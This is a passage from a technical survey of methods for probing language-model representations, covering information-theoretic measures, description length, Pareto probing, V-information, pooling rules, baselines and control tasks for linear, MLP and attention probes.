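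The same paper shows that "the vectors contain the sentence" may mean little in practice. Its algorithm recovers a prompt exactly from the token vectors at one layer. It runs the model on candidate tokens for the first position until one produces the matching vector, then moves to the next position. The algorithm therefore needs a copy of the model and the vector at every position. The last vector alone also identifies the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from it to future work.

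Real probes can miss information that their input contains. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context. BERT's vectors determine the word, so by the inequality they must hold at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText's. Yet the estimates of that information were higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish, the best of 50 probes on BERT, chosen on validation data, had a cross-entropy of 0.36 bits, while the best of 50 on fastText had 0.23, so the BERT probe had evidently failed to learn something in its input. On a task that depends more on context, labelling the grammatical relation between two words, the estimates were higher for BERT in every language, by at most 12% of the labels' entropy.

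The measurements thus depended on how easily a probe could learn from limited data, which mutual information does not measure. Pimentel and colleagues call for a formal measure of ease of extraction. They note that counting layers is not enough, because an MLP with one hidden layer can approximate any function if it has enough units. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) later proposed a version of mutual information that accounts for limited data and does not obey the data-processing inequality.

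### Pooling can lose information

The equality applies to a sentence's full set of token vectors, but different texts can have the same pooled vector, as the two film reviews with equal means showed. If the two reviews are equally likely, the token vectors hold one bit about whether the reviewer liked the film and the mean holds none. By the data-processing inequality, no MLP applied after the pooling can restore that bit:

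I(T; MLP(mean)) ≤ I(T; mean) ≤ I(T; token vectors)

Such collisions are certain at the embedding layer. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so their embeddings have the same mean. Adding a vector for each position doesn't change this, because both sentences use the same positions. After a few layers of attention, each word's vector depends on its context, so the two means will normally differ. Exact collisions are then probably as rare as they are for last-token vectors, although the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues does not cover means. But two means can differ and still be too close for any probe trained on a few thousand texts to tell apart.

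If a researcher trains larger and larger MLPs on mean-pooled vectors and accuracy levels off at 80%, the averaging may have removed the remaining information about the property or made it too hard to learn. In the second case, a researcher following the maximum information principle could wrongly conclude that the vectors hold no more information about the property. Using a larger classifier therefore doesn't replace trying another pooling rule. With last-token pooling in a decoder-only model, the pooled vector in theory determines the text, so any limit must come from the text itself or from how hard the information is to extract.

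### Description length

If accuracy alone gives too much credit to large probes, one remedy is to penalize a probe for its complexity. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, do this by imagining that Alice has the vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice must send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same trained probe, a label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send, so a label the probe predicts confidently and correctly takes almost none. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the total number of bits must include those needed to get it to him. Voita and Titov calculate this total in two ways.

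With the **variational code**, Alice sends the probe's weights and then the labels. Sending every weight to many decimal places would be wasteful, so she sends a probability distribution β over the weights that is only as precise as the task requires. She and Bob have agreed beforehand on a prior distribution α. The total is

description length = KL(β ‖ α) + average over β of Σ −log₂ p(correct label)

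The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of bits needed to move from the prior to β. A weight that stays close to the prior adds few bits. Training minimises the total, and in Voita and Titov's version it also removes units that add more bits than they save.

With the **online code**, Alice sends the labels in blocks and never sends the probe's weights. She sends the first block uncompressed. Alice and Bob then train the same probe on that block, from the same starting values, and use it to encode the next block in fewer bits. They retrain on everything sent so far after each block, until Bob has all the labels. A probe's complexity adds to the total code length through the extra bits needed for the early blocks, when the probe has not yet learned much.

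The online code can distinguish two properties that probes eventually predict equally well, as a made-up example with 1,000 yes/no labels shows. The first 100 labels take 100 bits for either property. If the property is easy to learn, the next 300 labels might take 0.2 bits each and the last 600 might take 0.1 bits each, for a total of 220 bits. If the probe needs most of the data before it predicts well, those two groups might take 0.9 and 0.5 bits per label, for a total of 670 bits.

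Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and its control task with random tags. The probe was an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table shows test accuracy and the length of the variational code in kilobits. A code that treated all 45 tags as equally likely would need about 5,100 kilobits.

| ELMo vectors | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
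|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

At the first layer, the probe was only 5.6 points more accurate on the real tags, but the random tags took more than five times as many bits to encode. The online code gave similar lengths, with 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. Training with the variational code cut the two hidden layers to 55 and 35 units for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the random ones. On the embeddings, the probe was more accurate on the random tags, but the real tags still had shorter codes. When Voita and Titov repeated the embedding comparison with ten probe settings, the real tags had shorter codes in all ten but higher accuracy in only two.

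A short description length shows that a property is easy to extract, but it doesn't show that the model computed it, which selectivity was meant to help settle. Hewitt and Liang found ELMo's second layer more selective than its first, but the real tags take fewer bits to encode from the first layer. These results are compatible, because a probe may learn the tags easily because it can easily identify the word. The embeddings contain no context, yet they shorten the code for the real tags to about a thirtieth of its full length.

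The method also works with learned pooling. Voita and Titov tested probes that pool the vectors in a span of words with attention and give the result to an MLP. One task was to label phrases, for example as noun phrases. The variational code took 603 kilobits with ELMo's first layer, 877 when the layers above the embeddings had random weights, and 1,181 with the embeddings alone. The online code took 570, 1,081 and 1,149 kilobits. Under the online code, the probe has to learn where to attend from the same labels, so the code length includes the bits needed to learn the pooling. Both codes give the same order, but the random layers are about halfway between the embeddings and the trained layer under the variational code and close to the embeddings under the online code.

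Those tasks had up to two million labels. Voita and Titov's first block was 0.1% of the data, which would be two texts in a set of 2,000. A researcher who labels whole texts therefore needs a larger first block, and the choice of block sizes affects the total more.

### Accuracy and complexity as separate measures

Description length combines a probe's errors and complexity into one number. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues instead train many probes on the same vectors and plot each one's accuracy against its complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The Pareto optimal probes form a curve, and researchers can compare two kinds of vector by comparing their curves.

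Pimentel et al. (2020) measured the complexity of a linear probe by its rank or by its nuclear norm, a measure of the overall size of its weight matrix that also favours low rank. For MLPs, they shuffled the training labels and measured how many the probe could memorise. Unlike Hewitt and Liang, they shuffled the labels of individual word occurrences, so there was no rule to carry over to new sentences, and they measured accuracy on the training data.

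With very simple linear probes, one-hot codes, which identify a word but contain nothing about its context, gave more accurate part-of-speech tagging than BERT. Parts of speech depend mostly on the word itself. A dictionary that gives each word a label from the training data got 86% of English tags right. A probe too simple to use much beyond the word's identity does best with vectors that contain the identity in the plainest form. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot codes and fastText gave more accurate tagging than BERT at every level of probe complexity, measured by nuclear norm. The comparison probably favors one-hot codes, because each word's vector was learned along with the probe, while the complexity measure covered only the probe's weight table.

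The result is a problem for anyone who would choose the simplest probe and then rank models by its score, because a word list would then rank above BERT for encoding grammar. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues blame the tasks as well as the probes, and recommend harder tasks. When the probe had to find each word's parent in the sentence, the area under the English curve was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot codes. BERT also led in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but in Marathi it scored 0.25 to fastText's 0.27.

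*Pareto Probing* also objects that description length depends on the prior. Suppose the prior favours small weights. If we multiply every vector by 10, the probe needs weights only a tenth as large to produce the same scores, so the same predictions take fewer bits to send, even though the vectors contain the same information. More generally, a researcher can choose a prior that makes almost any probe look simple.

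This objection applies most directly to the variational code. The online code has no explicit prior over weights, and Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues accept that it can compare quite different kinds of probe. But the probe's starting values and training method act much like a prior, since they determine which patterns it learns first. Voita and Titov's results were stable across ten settings, which is some reassurance, but all ten were MLPs with one or two hidden layers. The Pareto curves have a similar problem because a researcher has to choose a measure of complexity, and that choice is part of the reason one-hot codes do well under some measures.

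### Choosing the probe by Bayesian evidence

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, let the data choose the complexity of the probe. For each kind of vector they consider linear probes and MLPs with one or two hidden layers of 100 units, each with many possible strengths of weight decay. They then pick the option with the highest evidence, which is the probability that probes drawn from the prior would give to the observed labels:

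evidence = average over probes f from the prior of p(labels | f, vectors)

Evidence penalises probes that are too simple or too flexible. For example, eight texts whose vectors have two coordinates can be labelled yes or no in 256 ways, and by Cover's formula a linear probe with a constant can produce 58 of these. Suppose the linear probe's prior is uniform over those 58 labellings and a more flexible probe's prior is uniform over all 256. The linear probe's evidence is then 1/58 if the true labelling is one of the 58 and zero otherwise, while the flexible probe's evidence is 1/256 in either case. The evidence is therefore higher for the linear probe whenever that probe can produce the true labelling, and higher for the flexible probe when it can't.

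On tasks about single words and pairs of words, the evidence seldom favoured a linear probe, except on vectors of pure noise. Immer and colleagues conclude that linear probes should not be the default and do not necessarily measure how easily information can be extracted. They also found that linear probes on BERT's vectors could overfit. On German part-of-speech data, weak weight decay produced a growing gap between training and test performance. When each weight could have its own decay strength, the best linear probe for English set many weights to nearly zero. Requiring a probe to be linear is therefore different from requiring it to be simple, as Cover's count suggests.

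This only partly answers the objection about priors. As Immer and colleagues note, description length and evidence are equivalent for a probabilistic model, so evidence depends on a prior too. Their improvement is to choose among many priors for each kind of vector instead of fixing one for all, though the researcher still decides which priors to include.

Random vectors never had higher evidence than pretrained ones, which the paper presents as a success. This was an easy test, because each example was given a new random vector, which contains no information about the text. A network with random weights is a harder case, because its vectors preserve information about the words.

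In their experiments on whole passages, Immer and colleagues averaged each passage's token vectors and tested tasks such as BoolQ, which asks a yes/no question about a passage, and RTE, which asks whether one text follows from another. On both, the evidence favoured a linear probe but was barely higher than for random vectors. The probes may simply have learned to give the most common answer, and the researchers suspect that averaging was the cause. If they had looked only at the size of the chosen probe, they could have concluded that these difficult tasks need only a linear classifier. Evidence can select the best classifier for a pooled vector, but a poor pooling rule can make every classifier look equally bad.

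### Information that a given kind of probe can use

Mutual information is the same for a linear probe and an unlimited one, which is why it cannot express ease of extraction. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the problem with intercepted messages in code. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, but are useless to someone who can't decrypt them. Their alternative, V-information, measures what a stated family of probes V can extract:

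I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

H_V(T | R) is the lowest average cross-entropy a probe in V can reach with the vectors, and H_V(T) is the lowest a probe in V can reach without them. If V includes every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. For a smaller family, it is the same or lower.

In the negation example, if the four phrases are equally likely, the best linear probe gives every phrase a probability of one half. The V-information about sentiment is therefore 0 bits for linear probes, but 1 bit for MLPs. If the model's next layer multiplies the coordinates for the adjective and for "not" and stores the result in a third coordinate, the V-information for linear probes rises to 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 bit in both layers.

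So computation can increase V-information, and the data-processing inequality does not hold for it. This doesn't contradict information theory because, as *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, the processing only makes existing information more usable. V-information gives a precise meaning to Alain and Bengio's claim that layers change the form of information without adding any. It also explains why a trained network can be better than an untrained one, even when someone could in principle recover the same text from both.

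For whole texts, the family V has to include the pooling rule. In the film example, the V-information is 0 bits for any classifier on the mean and 1 bit for attention probes. Attention probes include the mean-pooled linear probe as a special case, so their V-information cannot be lower than that of linear probes on the mean. An experiment is needed to measure how large any advantage is and whether a probe can learn to use it from the available data.

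A measured score also depends on more than V-information. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* divides a probe's test cross-entropy into four parts: the uncertainty that would remain even with a perfect probe, error from the limits of the probe family, error from training that doesn't find the family's best probe, and chance variation in the test set. Training error should be minor for small families, but for a family as large as BERT itself it could exceed the error from the family's limits, in which case the score mostly reflects how well training went.

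### Matching the probe to part of the model

V-information leaves open which family of probes to use. The architectural bottleneck principle bases this choice on the model's architecture. Under it, a probe that measures how much information a component could extract from its input should have exactly the same form as that component. The probe is therefore linear for the final layer, which is linear, and nonlinear elsewhere.

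The 2022 paper applies the principle to attention heads, since attention is the only part of a transformer that can combine information from several words. Its attentional probe has a key table K and a query table Q, which reduce each token vector to 64 numbers, as BERT's own heads do. The logit for words i and j is

a_ij = (K h_i) · (Q h_j)

The probe uses the weight w_ij, after softmax, as a score for a grammatical link between words i and j. The probability of a dependency tree is the product of its link weights, divided by the sum of these products over all possible trees. There are too many trees to list, but a known theorem gives the sum efficiently. Training adjusts only K and Q.

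An English sentence and its syntax tree share an estimated 31.2 bits of information on average. A larger neural parser provided this estimate of their mutual information, which is the same for all the models. The attentional probe extracted 28.0 bits from BERT's seventh layer, or 90% of the estimate, compared with 27.7 bits from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa, two related models.

The best result with a symmetric version, in which K and Q are the same table, was about 23 bits. Researchers had often used such probes to study syntax. They had good reason to want a simple probe, but this one was more restricted than the model's own heads. It therefore underestimated what the heads could extract by about 5 bits.

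An untrained transformer with BERT's architecture did not yield most of the syntax in this way. The data-processing argument implies that the untrained and trained models should contain the same amount of information about the tree. Their V-information differs, so training must have put the information in a form that an attention head can use.

The principle concerns what a component could do. To see what BERT's heads actually do, Pimentel and colleagues put the model's own attention weights into the tree formula. No single head's weights strongly resembled syntax trees. The syntax may be spread across several heads, each covering a few kinds of link, or BERT may make little use of the syntax its heads could extract. The 28.0 bits are an upper bound on the information one head of this form uses to set its weights, and nobody knows how close the actual amount is to that bound.

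### How far this supports attention pooling

Attention probes for whole texts have one learned query per head instead of a query for every word, but they still have a close relative inside the model. Consider a head that gathers information at the last token, n. Its logit for token t is

(K h_t) · (Q h_n) = h_t · (KᵀQ h_n)

If h_n were the same for every text, KᵀQ h_n would be a fixed vector and would play the same role as the probe's query. In the model, h_n changes with the text, so a head can attend to a date after one question and a name after another, which a probe with one fixed query can't do. The probe is roughly a restricted version of a head, so a good score with such a probe is fair evidence that a head at the end of the text could gather the same information. The probe's value vector also fits this comparison, because it amounts to a linear reading of the head's output.

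A probe with several heads also fits the principle, because a transformer layer runs many heads in parallel and adds their outputs to the same vector. A probe that sums the scores of eight heads resembles part of one layer. It supports the broader claim that a layer could combine this evidence, though perhaps no single head could.

An MLP before the attention, as in Kramár and colleagues' probe, is harder to justify. Transformers do contain this sequence, since one layer's feed-forward step comes just before the next layer's attention step. To match it, researchers would have to read the vectors just before a feed-forward step and add the MLP's output to each vector, as the model does, instead of replacing the vector. If they read the vectors after the feed-forward step, the extra MLP performs a computation that the model does not do at that point, because its next step is attention. Even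 a well-matched probe of this kind covers two steps from different layers. If researchers kept adding steps, the probe would eventually become a second language model, and its success would be weak evidence about what the vectors contain.

Mean pooling corresponds to an attention head that gives every token equal weight, but a standard transformer has no exact counterpart to taking the maximum score over tokens or windows.

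### What unlimited nonlinear maps can find

Intervention can't reliably test whether a model uses what a probe found if the probe can be any nonlinear map, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They studied causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. Researchers learn an alignment map, a reversible function that turns a hidden vector into new coordinates, and assign some of these coordinates to a variable in the algorithm. They then run the network on two inputs, copy the variable's coordinates from one run to the other, and convert the result back into a hidden vector. The intervention counts as a success if the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts.

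Sutter and colleagues prove that, with no limit on the alignment map, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm that gives the same outputs. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs produce different hidden vectors. The reasoning is related to the data-processing argument. If a vector identifies its input, a sufficiently complex map can compute from the vector whatever the algorithm would have computed from that input.

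One test of the problem used a task in which a language model has to name the recipient in an unfinished sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". With nonlinear maps, interventions on randomly initialised models succeeded 100% of the time. The method also matched the algorithm to small trained models that could not do the task. A perfect score on the intervention test was therefore no evidence that the model had learned the algorithm.

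The result shows that even interventions can't support a claim about a model if the alignment map does all the computation, so using them doesn't justify unlimited complexity. These maps are not ordinary probes, however, and the result does not mean that every MLP probe is meaningless. Barez and colleagues warn of a similar danger for probes, which is that a highly nonlinear one may construct a property from noise. "Noise" is somewhat misleading for random networks, because their vectors still preserve the input and a probe may be computing the property from it.

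Sutter and colleagues also found that the map needed for perfect success became simpler as training progressed. So measuring the complexity needed to reach a given score may detect learning that can't be seen from the best achievable score alone. Barez and colleagues recommend using the least expressive probe unless there is a reason to use a more expressive one, and checking the claim with particular care if an MLP succeeds where a linear probe fails.

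## Baselines that separate the pooling from the model

A probe with a simple classifier can still compute a property that the model has not, if the pooling combines evidence from a whole text. Suppose a linear probe scores tokens in angry emails higher than tokens in calm ones, but only by a tenth of a standard deviation on average. A single token's score then ranks a random angry email above a random calm one 53% of the time, barely better than chance. If the tokens vary independently, the average score over 200 tokens does so 84% of the time. The probe can therefore detect angry emails even if no single token vector encodes that the email is angry.

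Probes that classify whole prompts can depend heavily on single words. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes trained to detect malicious prompts. They wrongly flagged 40–80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Probes on the first, middle and last layers behaved similarly, and all did much worse on unfamiliar data. If a probe works as well on the first layer as on the last, it is probably using little of what the model computes in between.

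### Edge probing

Tenney and colleagues designed edge probing so that the probe could not gather clues from across a sentence. The probe receives one or two marked spans of words and predicts a label for the span, or for the relation between the two. In "The burst has been caused by water hammer pressure", the spans are "burst" and "pressure", and the correct label is that the pressure caused the burst. The probe works in three steps:

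1. A learned projection reduces each token vector to 256 numbers. Each span has its own projection, so the probe can look for different things in the two spans.
2. Attention pooling combines the projected vectors within each span.
3. The probe joins the two pooled vectors and passes them to a two-layer MLP, which gives each possible label its own probability.

The word "caused" reveals the label, but it lies outside both spans, so the probe cannot read its vector. The probe can succeed only if the model has carried information about "caused" into the vectors for "burst" or "pressure", or if those two words alone make the label likely. Tenney and colleagues restricted the probe to the spans because pooling over a full sentence makes it hard to tell whether the information was in the span or came from other words.

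The restriction limits which tokens the probe can read, but the model can still move information from other tokens into those it reads. *Spying on your neighbors* (2020) reports that a probe can often recover features of the surrounding words almost perfectly from a single token's vector. The vector for "pressure" might therefore contain a trace of "caused" even if the model has not computed the property being probed, and the MLP probe might compute that property from the trace.

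To measure what the words alone contribute, Tenney and colleagues trained the same probe on each model's context-free word vectors. The table shows F1 scores for ELMo.

| Task | Word vectors only | Full ELMo |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 90.4 | 96.7 |
| Type of phrase | 69.1 | 84.6 |
| Relation between two things | 55.7 | 77.8 |
| Properties of a participant, such as awareness | 82.1 | 83.1 |
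| Reference of an ambiguous pronoun | 54.3 | 53.5 |
| Average over all tasks | 75.4 | 84.4 |

For a participant's properties, the F1 score was 83.1 with context and 82.1 with the word vectors alone, a gain of one point. On average, context added about nine points.

To find out how much of ELMo's gain over its word vectors came from training, Tenney and colleagues replaced all the weights above the word vectors with random orthonormal matrices, which mix the coordinates without stretching them. This untrained network also beat the word vectors, but the learned weights accounted for over 70% of the full model's gain. The rest, at most about three points, required only an architecture that mixes neighbouring words in some fixed way.

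Another baseline kept the context-free word vectors but let the probe combine them, by replacing the projection with a convolution, a learned weighted sum over each word and its neighbours. This closed 72% of the gap to full ELMo with one neighbour on each side, and 79% with two. These percentages can't be added to the 70% for training, because ELMo learned to gather local context from unlabelled text, while the convolution learned to do so from the probe's labels. Most of ELMo's advantage is therefore real but doesn't show that the model does more than combine neighbouring words.

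The evidence for more than that comes from distant words. When the probe had to label the grammatical relation between two words, the convolution and the untrained network did well on neighbouring words, but their scores fell rapidly as the distance grew. Full ELMo lost only seven points between adjacent words and words eight tokens apart.

On relation classification, Tenney and colleagues also gave the word-vector probe a bag of words, a record of which words occur anywhere in the sentence. The bag of words recovered more than 70% of ELMo's 22-point gain, since words such as "caused" often reveal the relation. On most other tasks it recovered much less. A probe that pools over the whole text reads every token, so it always has something like this bag of words available.

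### A procedure for pooled probes

A researcher who labels whole texts cannot restrict the probe to a span, so they must measure the effects that edge probing rules out by design. Four baselines cover most of these effects. Each baseline needs its own training run, because weights fitted to one set of vectors don't work on another.

| Baseline | What the researcher changes | What the score measures |
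|---|---|---|
| Embedding layer | The same pooling and classifier read the input embeddings | What the probe can get from the words alone |
| Untrained model | Random weights replace the trained ones | What the architecture provides without learning |
| Shuffled labels | The training labels are in random order | Errors in the experiment and, on the training texts, capacity |
| Uniform weights | The query vector stays at zero while the rest trains | The score without learned attention |

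**The embedding layer.** Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, trained mean-pooled linear probes on Llama-3.2-3B to recognise which of ten emotions a short description of a situation expressed. They report these accuracies:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chance | 10.0% |
| Shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Embedding layer | 54.5% |
| Word counts weighted by rarity | 54.6% |
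| Layer 11 | 63.6% |

The probe at layer 11 beat chance by 53.6 points, but 44.5 of these were available before the first layer. The embedding probe and the word counts scored almost the same because the mean of the embeddings depends only on how often each word occurs. The layers added the other 9.1 points, well beyond the sampling error for 800 test texts. In tests on pairs of emotions, the hidden vectors beat word counts by 10.5 points for "furious" and "grateful" but did slightly worse for "afraid" and "terrified".

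The embedding-layer baseline is uninformative with last-token pooling. Prompts in a chat format usually end in the same token, so they have the same final embedding and the baseline scores at chance, even when the words in the prompt predict the label. A classifier trained on word counts or on the mean of the embeddings is then a better comparison.

*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared last-token probes with text-only baselines. Both predicted whether a user's request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something, as a booking does. In four models, the probes got all three right for 92.5% to 94.8% of requests, compared with 86.0% for the best baseline, which counted words and short strings of letters. The researchers then wrote 220 requests with misleading words. One mentions a report titled "Current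 Stock", which suggests a need to check live inventory, but the request already gives the number asked for. On these requests, the probes scored 58.2% to 62.3% and the best baseline scored 38.6%.

The probes' lead thus grew from 7–9 points to 20–24. This is stronger evidence than the ordinary test provides that the vectors contain more than word clues. The probes still lost more than 30 points, so they probably relied partly on the same clues.

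Researchers who use an untrained model as a baseline need to state which weights they randomised. Tenney and colleagues kept the trained word vectors. Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, randomised every parameter of Mistral-7B, including the embeddings. Their mean-pooled probes recognised a text's genre with F1 scores of up to 98% on one dataset and 71% on another, and did worse on the randomised copy. They conclude that the probes rely on true representations rather than spurious correlations.

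A probe could score higher on a trained model than on one with random embeddings even if the trained model's layers added nothing. In trained embeddings, related words have similar vectors, so a probe that has learned that "stir" marks instructions can extend this to "whisk". Random embeddings lack this structure. Only a baseline with trained embeddings can rule out the possibility that the embeddings alone explain the higher score.

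Such baselines can be strong. In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) passed trained word embeddings through networks with random weights, pooled the outputs and trained a linear classifier on ten tasks. The best random network averaged 1.7 points below InferSent and 0.4 points above SkipThought, both trained sentence encoders. Using a random matrix to expand each embedding from 300 numbers to 4,096 raised accuracy at sorting questions by type from 81.5% to 88.8%. A baseline's vectors should therefore be as long as the model's, which is automatic when both come from the same transformer.

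Pooling can also make an untrained model too weak a baseline. In *Analyzing analytical methods*, Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020) probed speech models for phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language. In one recurrent network, a probe that read a single moment of speech did nearly as well when the network's weights were random as when they were trained. When the probe had to predict which phonemes occurred anywhere in an utterance from the mean of the network's vectors, it did much better with the trained network. Chrupała and colleagues explain that the random network's vectors averaged out to nearly zero. The gap after pooling therefore partly reflects the effect of averaging on the random network's vectors, which had contained phoneme information at each moment.

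A large gap can remain after averaging even when this problem isn't the cause, and probing single positions helps to show whether it is. Repeating the training from several starting points also helps, because Chrupała and colleagues found attention pooling more erratic than mean pooling. Chance is a poor baseline because probes can beat it even on untrained models. *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models* (2024) reports that probes on averaged vectors distinguished "l" from "r" with 62–71% accuracy in untrained models and 90–99% in trained ones.

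**Shuffled labels.** Nothing in a new text predicts a random label, so the 10.6% in Bollepally and colleagues' experiment is not evidence that their probe was too small to memorise its training labels. Shuffling labels can reveal mistakes in the procedure. For example, a researcher who tries 30 layers on 200 test texts and reports the best accuracy will get about 57% on shuffled yes/no labels if the layers' errors are independent.

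The uniform-weights baseline is the mean-pooled linear probe. The researcher has to train its value vector from scratch, because the attention probe's value vector was fitted to the tokens that attention selected. The difference between the two probes' scores shows how much learned weights add at that layer, but not whether the model or the probe identified the important tokens. The researcher therefore needs the same comparison at the embedding layer.

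### A control task for whole texts

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks give every word a fixed random label. Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply the idea to properties of sentences. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gave each distinct phrase a random label, but accuracy fell to about chance for longer phrases. So many phrases are possible that the same one seldom appears twice in a probe's data, and whole texts recur even less often.

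The random choice can instead stay with the words. The following design extends Hewitt and Liang's recipe to whole texts, and is a proposal and not an established test:

1. List the words that occur in a moderate number of texts, in both the training and the test set.
2. Mark some of them at random.
3. Label a text positive if it contains at least one marked word.
4. Train the same probe, with the same pooling and at the same layer, and score it on held-out texts. Repeat this with several random sets of marked words.

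If a share p of the listed words is marked and a text contains k different listed words, the probability that the text is positive is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.7%, about 30% of texts with 50 listed words are positive, compared with 50% of those with 100 and 75% of those with 200. A probe could therefore score well by estimating length. To prevent this, the researcher should select equal numbers of positive and negative texts at each length.

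If accuracy is high on both the real and control tasks, the probe could have solved the real task with a list of words. If the control score is low, the probe could not learn an arbitrary list from that many texts. It may still have learned a list for the real task, because the words that indicate the real label are not arbitrary. "Superb", "excellent" and "wonderful" have similar vectors, so a probe can learn them together, while it has to learn randomly marked words one by one. The control task can therefore understate how much a probe gets from words, so it does not replace the embedding-layer baseline.

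Pimentel and colleagues object that the best solution to Hewitt and Liang's task is a lookup table, which makes the task unlike real language. The objection applies here too, and the choice of labelling rule also favours some kinds of pooling. If the label depends on whether the text contains one marked word, taking the highest token score works well, but taking the mean dilutes that word's effect. A fairer test of mean pooling would give every listed word a random value of +1 or −1 and label the text by the sign of the average.

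The control score depends on the vectors as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a word-level control task dropped substantially when random weights replaced the model's own. Researchers should therefore run the control at every layer they compare.

### Two layers and two pooling rules

The embedding-layer and uniform-weight baselines tell more together than apart. The accuracies in this table are invented.

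| | Embedding layer | Middle layer | Gain from the layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pooling | 0.70 | 0.88 | +0.18 |
| Attention pooling | 0.82 | 0.92 | +0.10 |
| Gain from attention | +0.12 | +0.04 | |

A paper that reported only the mean at the embedding layer and the attention probe at the middle layer would show a rise from 0.70 to 0.92 and might credit all 0.22 to the model. With attention pooling at both layers, the rise is 0.10, and the other 0.12 comes from replacing the mean with attention at the embedding layer. There is no single correct way to divide the 0.22, because the split depends on whether we change the pooling or the layer first. If we change the layer first, the layers add 0.18 and attention adds 0.04.

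The 0.82 still comes from words alone. A word has the same embedding wherever it appears, so its attention logit and value score are also the same. Without a position bias, the attention probe is a list with two numbers per word, and reordering the words would not change the text's score.

Attention pooling outperforms mean pooling by 0.12 on the embeddings but by only 0.04 at the middle layer. This suggests that the model has already done some of the selecting. It may have spread the important evidence over many tokens, or changed the representations of irrelevant tokens so that they no longer distort the mean. A gain that grew with depth would suggest that the model had concentrated the evidence in a few tokens, where mean pooling dilutes it.

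The shrinking gain can't prove this, partly because there is less room for improvement at the middle layer. Attention removes 40% of the mean's errors on the embeddings (from 0.30 to 0.18) and 33% at the middle layer (from 0.12 to 0.08), so its relative benefit hardly changes. The difference between the two gains, 0.08, is also more affected by chance than a single score. With 500 test texts and independent errors, its 95% margin is about 0.06, though testing all four probes on the same texts usually narrows it.

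The attention probe might also be harder to train on the middle layer's vectors, in which case a better-trained probe would show a larger gain. Layers with random weights also mix information between tokens, so the same pattern might appear in an untrained model. Repeating both middle-layer measurements on an untrained model would show whether the pattern comes from the model's training.

### When pooling changes the comparison between models

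The choice of pooling can also change which of two models seems to represent a property better. Boukhari (2026), in *Predict and Reconstruct*, trained two text encoders of the same architecture on Wikipedia. One learned only to fill in hidden words, while the other, the hybrid, also learned to predict the vectors of hidden passages. Boukhari then trained linear probes on the frozen encoders with several kinds of pooling. The table gives the hybrid's score minus the other encoder's, in points. The similarity task uses a rank correlation multiplied by 100, and the other tasks use accuracy.

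| Task | Mean | Maximum | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent token in a film-review sentence | −1.5 | −3.2 | −9.1 |
| Whether two sentences are paraphrases | −5.2 | +4.2 | −0.2 |
| How similar two sentences are | +6.0 | −2.7 | −0.6 |
| Sentiment of a film-review sentence | −0.1 | +0.5 | +0.8 |

Boukhari concludes that the hybrid encodes less information about individual words than the other encoder. It scores lower with all three pooling rules, but the gap is small with mean pooling and six times as large with attention pooling. On the paraphrase and similarity tasks, which encoder scores higher depends on the pooling rule. Those reversals could be noise, since the paraphrase set has only about 400 pairs and both encoders did poorly on these tasks.

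Boukhari also tried a weighted mean, but its weights started out uniform and were never trained, so it was practically the same calculation as the plain mean. The almost identical results therefore do not confirm, as Boukhari claims, that the differences come from the encoders and not from the pooling. A better check would compare each encoder with its own embedding layer under every pooling rule. If the hybrid's word information were already lower at its embeddings, for example, the difference would not come from how its layers process context.

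## How linear, MLP and attention probes compare in tests

No probe design performs best in every comparison. The ranking depends on where the evidence lies in a text, how long the texts are, how much training data the probe has and how much the test data differ from the training data. The training method also affects the ranking, and researchers often change it along with the design, which makes some results hard to interpret.

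### Where the evidence lies

EleutherAI compared last-token, mean and attention probes on two collections of datasets. The probes were trained on vectors from three layers of each of two small models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B. Mean probes generally beat last-token probes on MOSAIC, a collection of eleven datasets that includes news articles, bank customers' questions and Amazon reviews, but last-token probes generally did better on the other collection, Neurons in a Haystack.

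On MOSAIC, attention probes with eight heads mostly outperformed mean-pooled probes, while those with one head gave mixed results. Going from one head to two helped about as much as going from two to eight. On Neurons in a Haystack, even one head outperformed mean pooling, but eight heads had no clear advantage over last-token probes. EleutherAI concludes that attention probes mostly match whichever fixed pooling rule suits the dataset. This is useful to a researcher who doesn't know in advance where the evidence is, but it doesn't mean that attention probes are more accurate in general.

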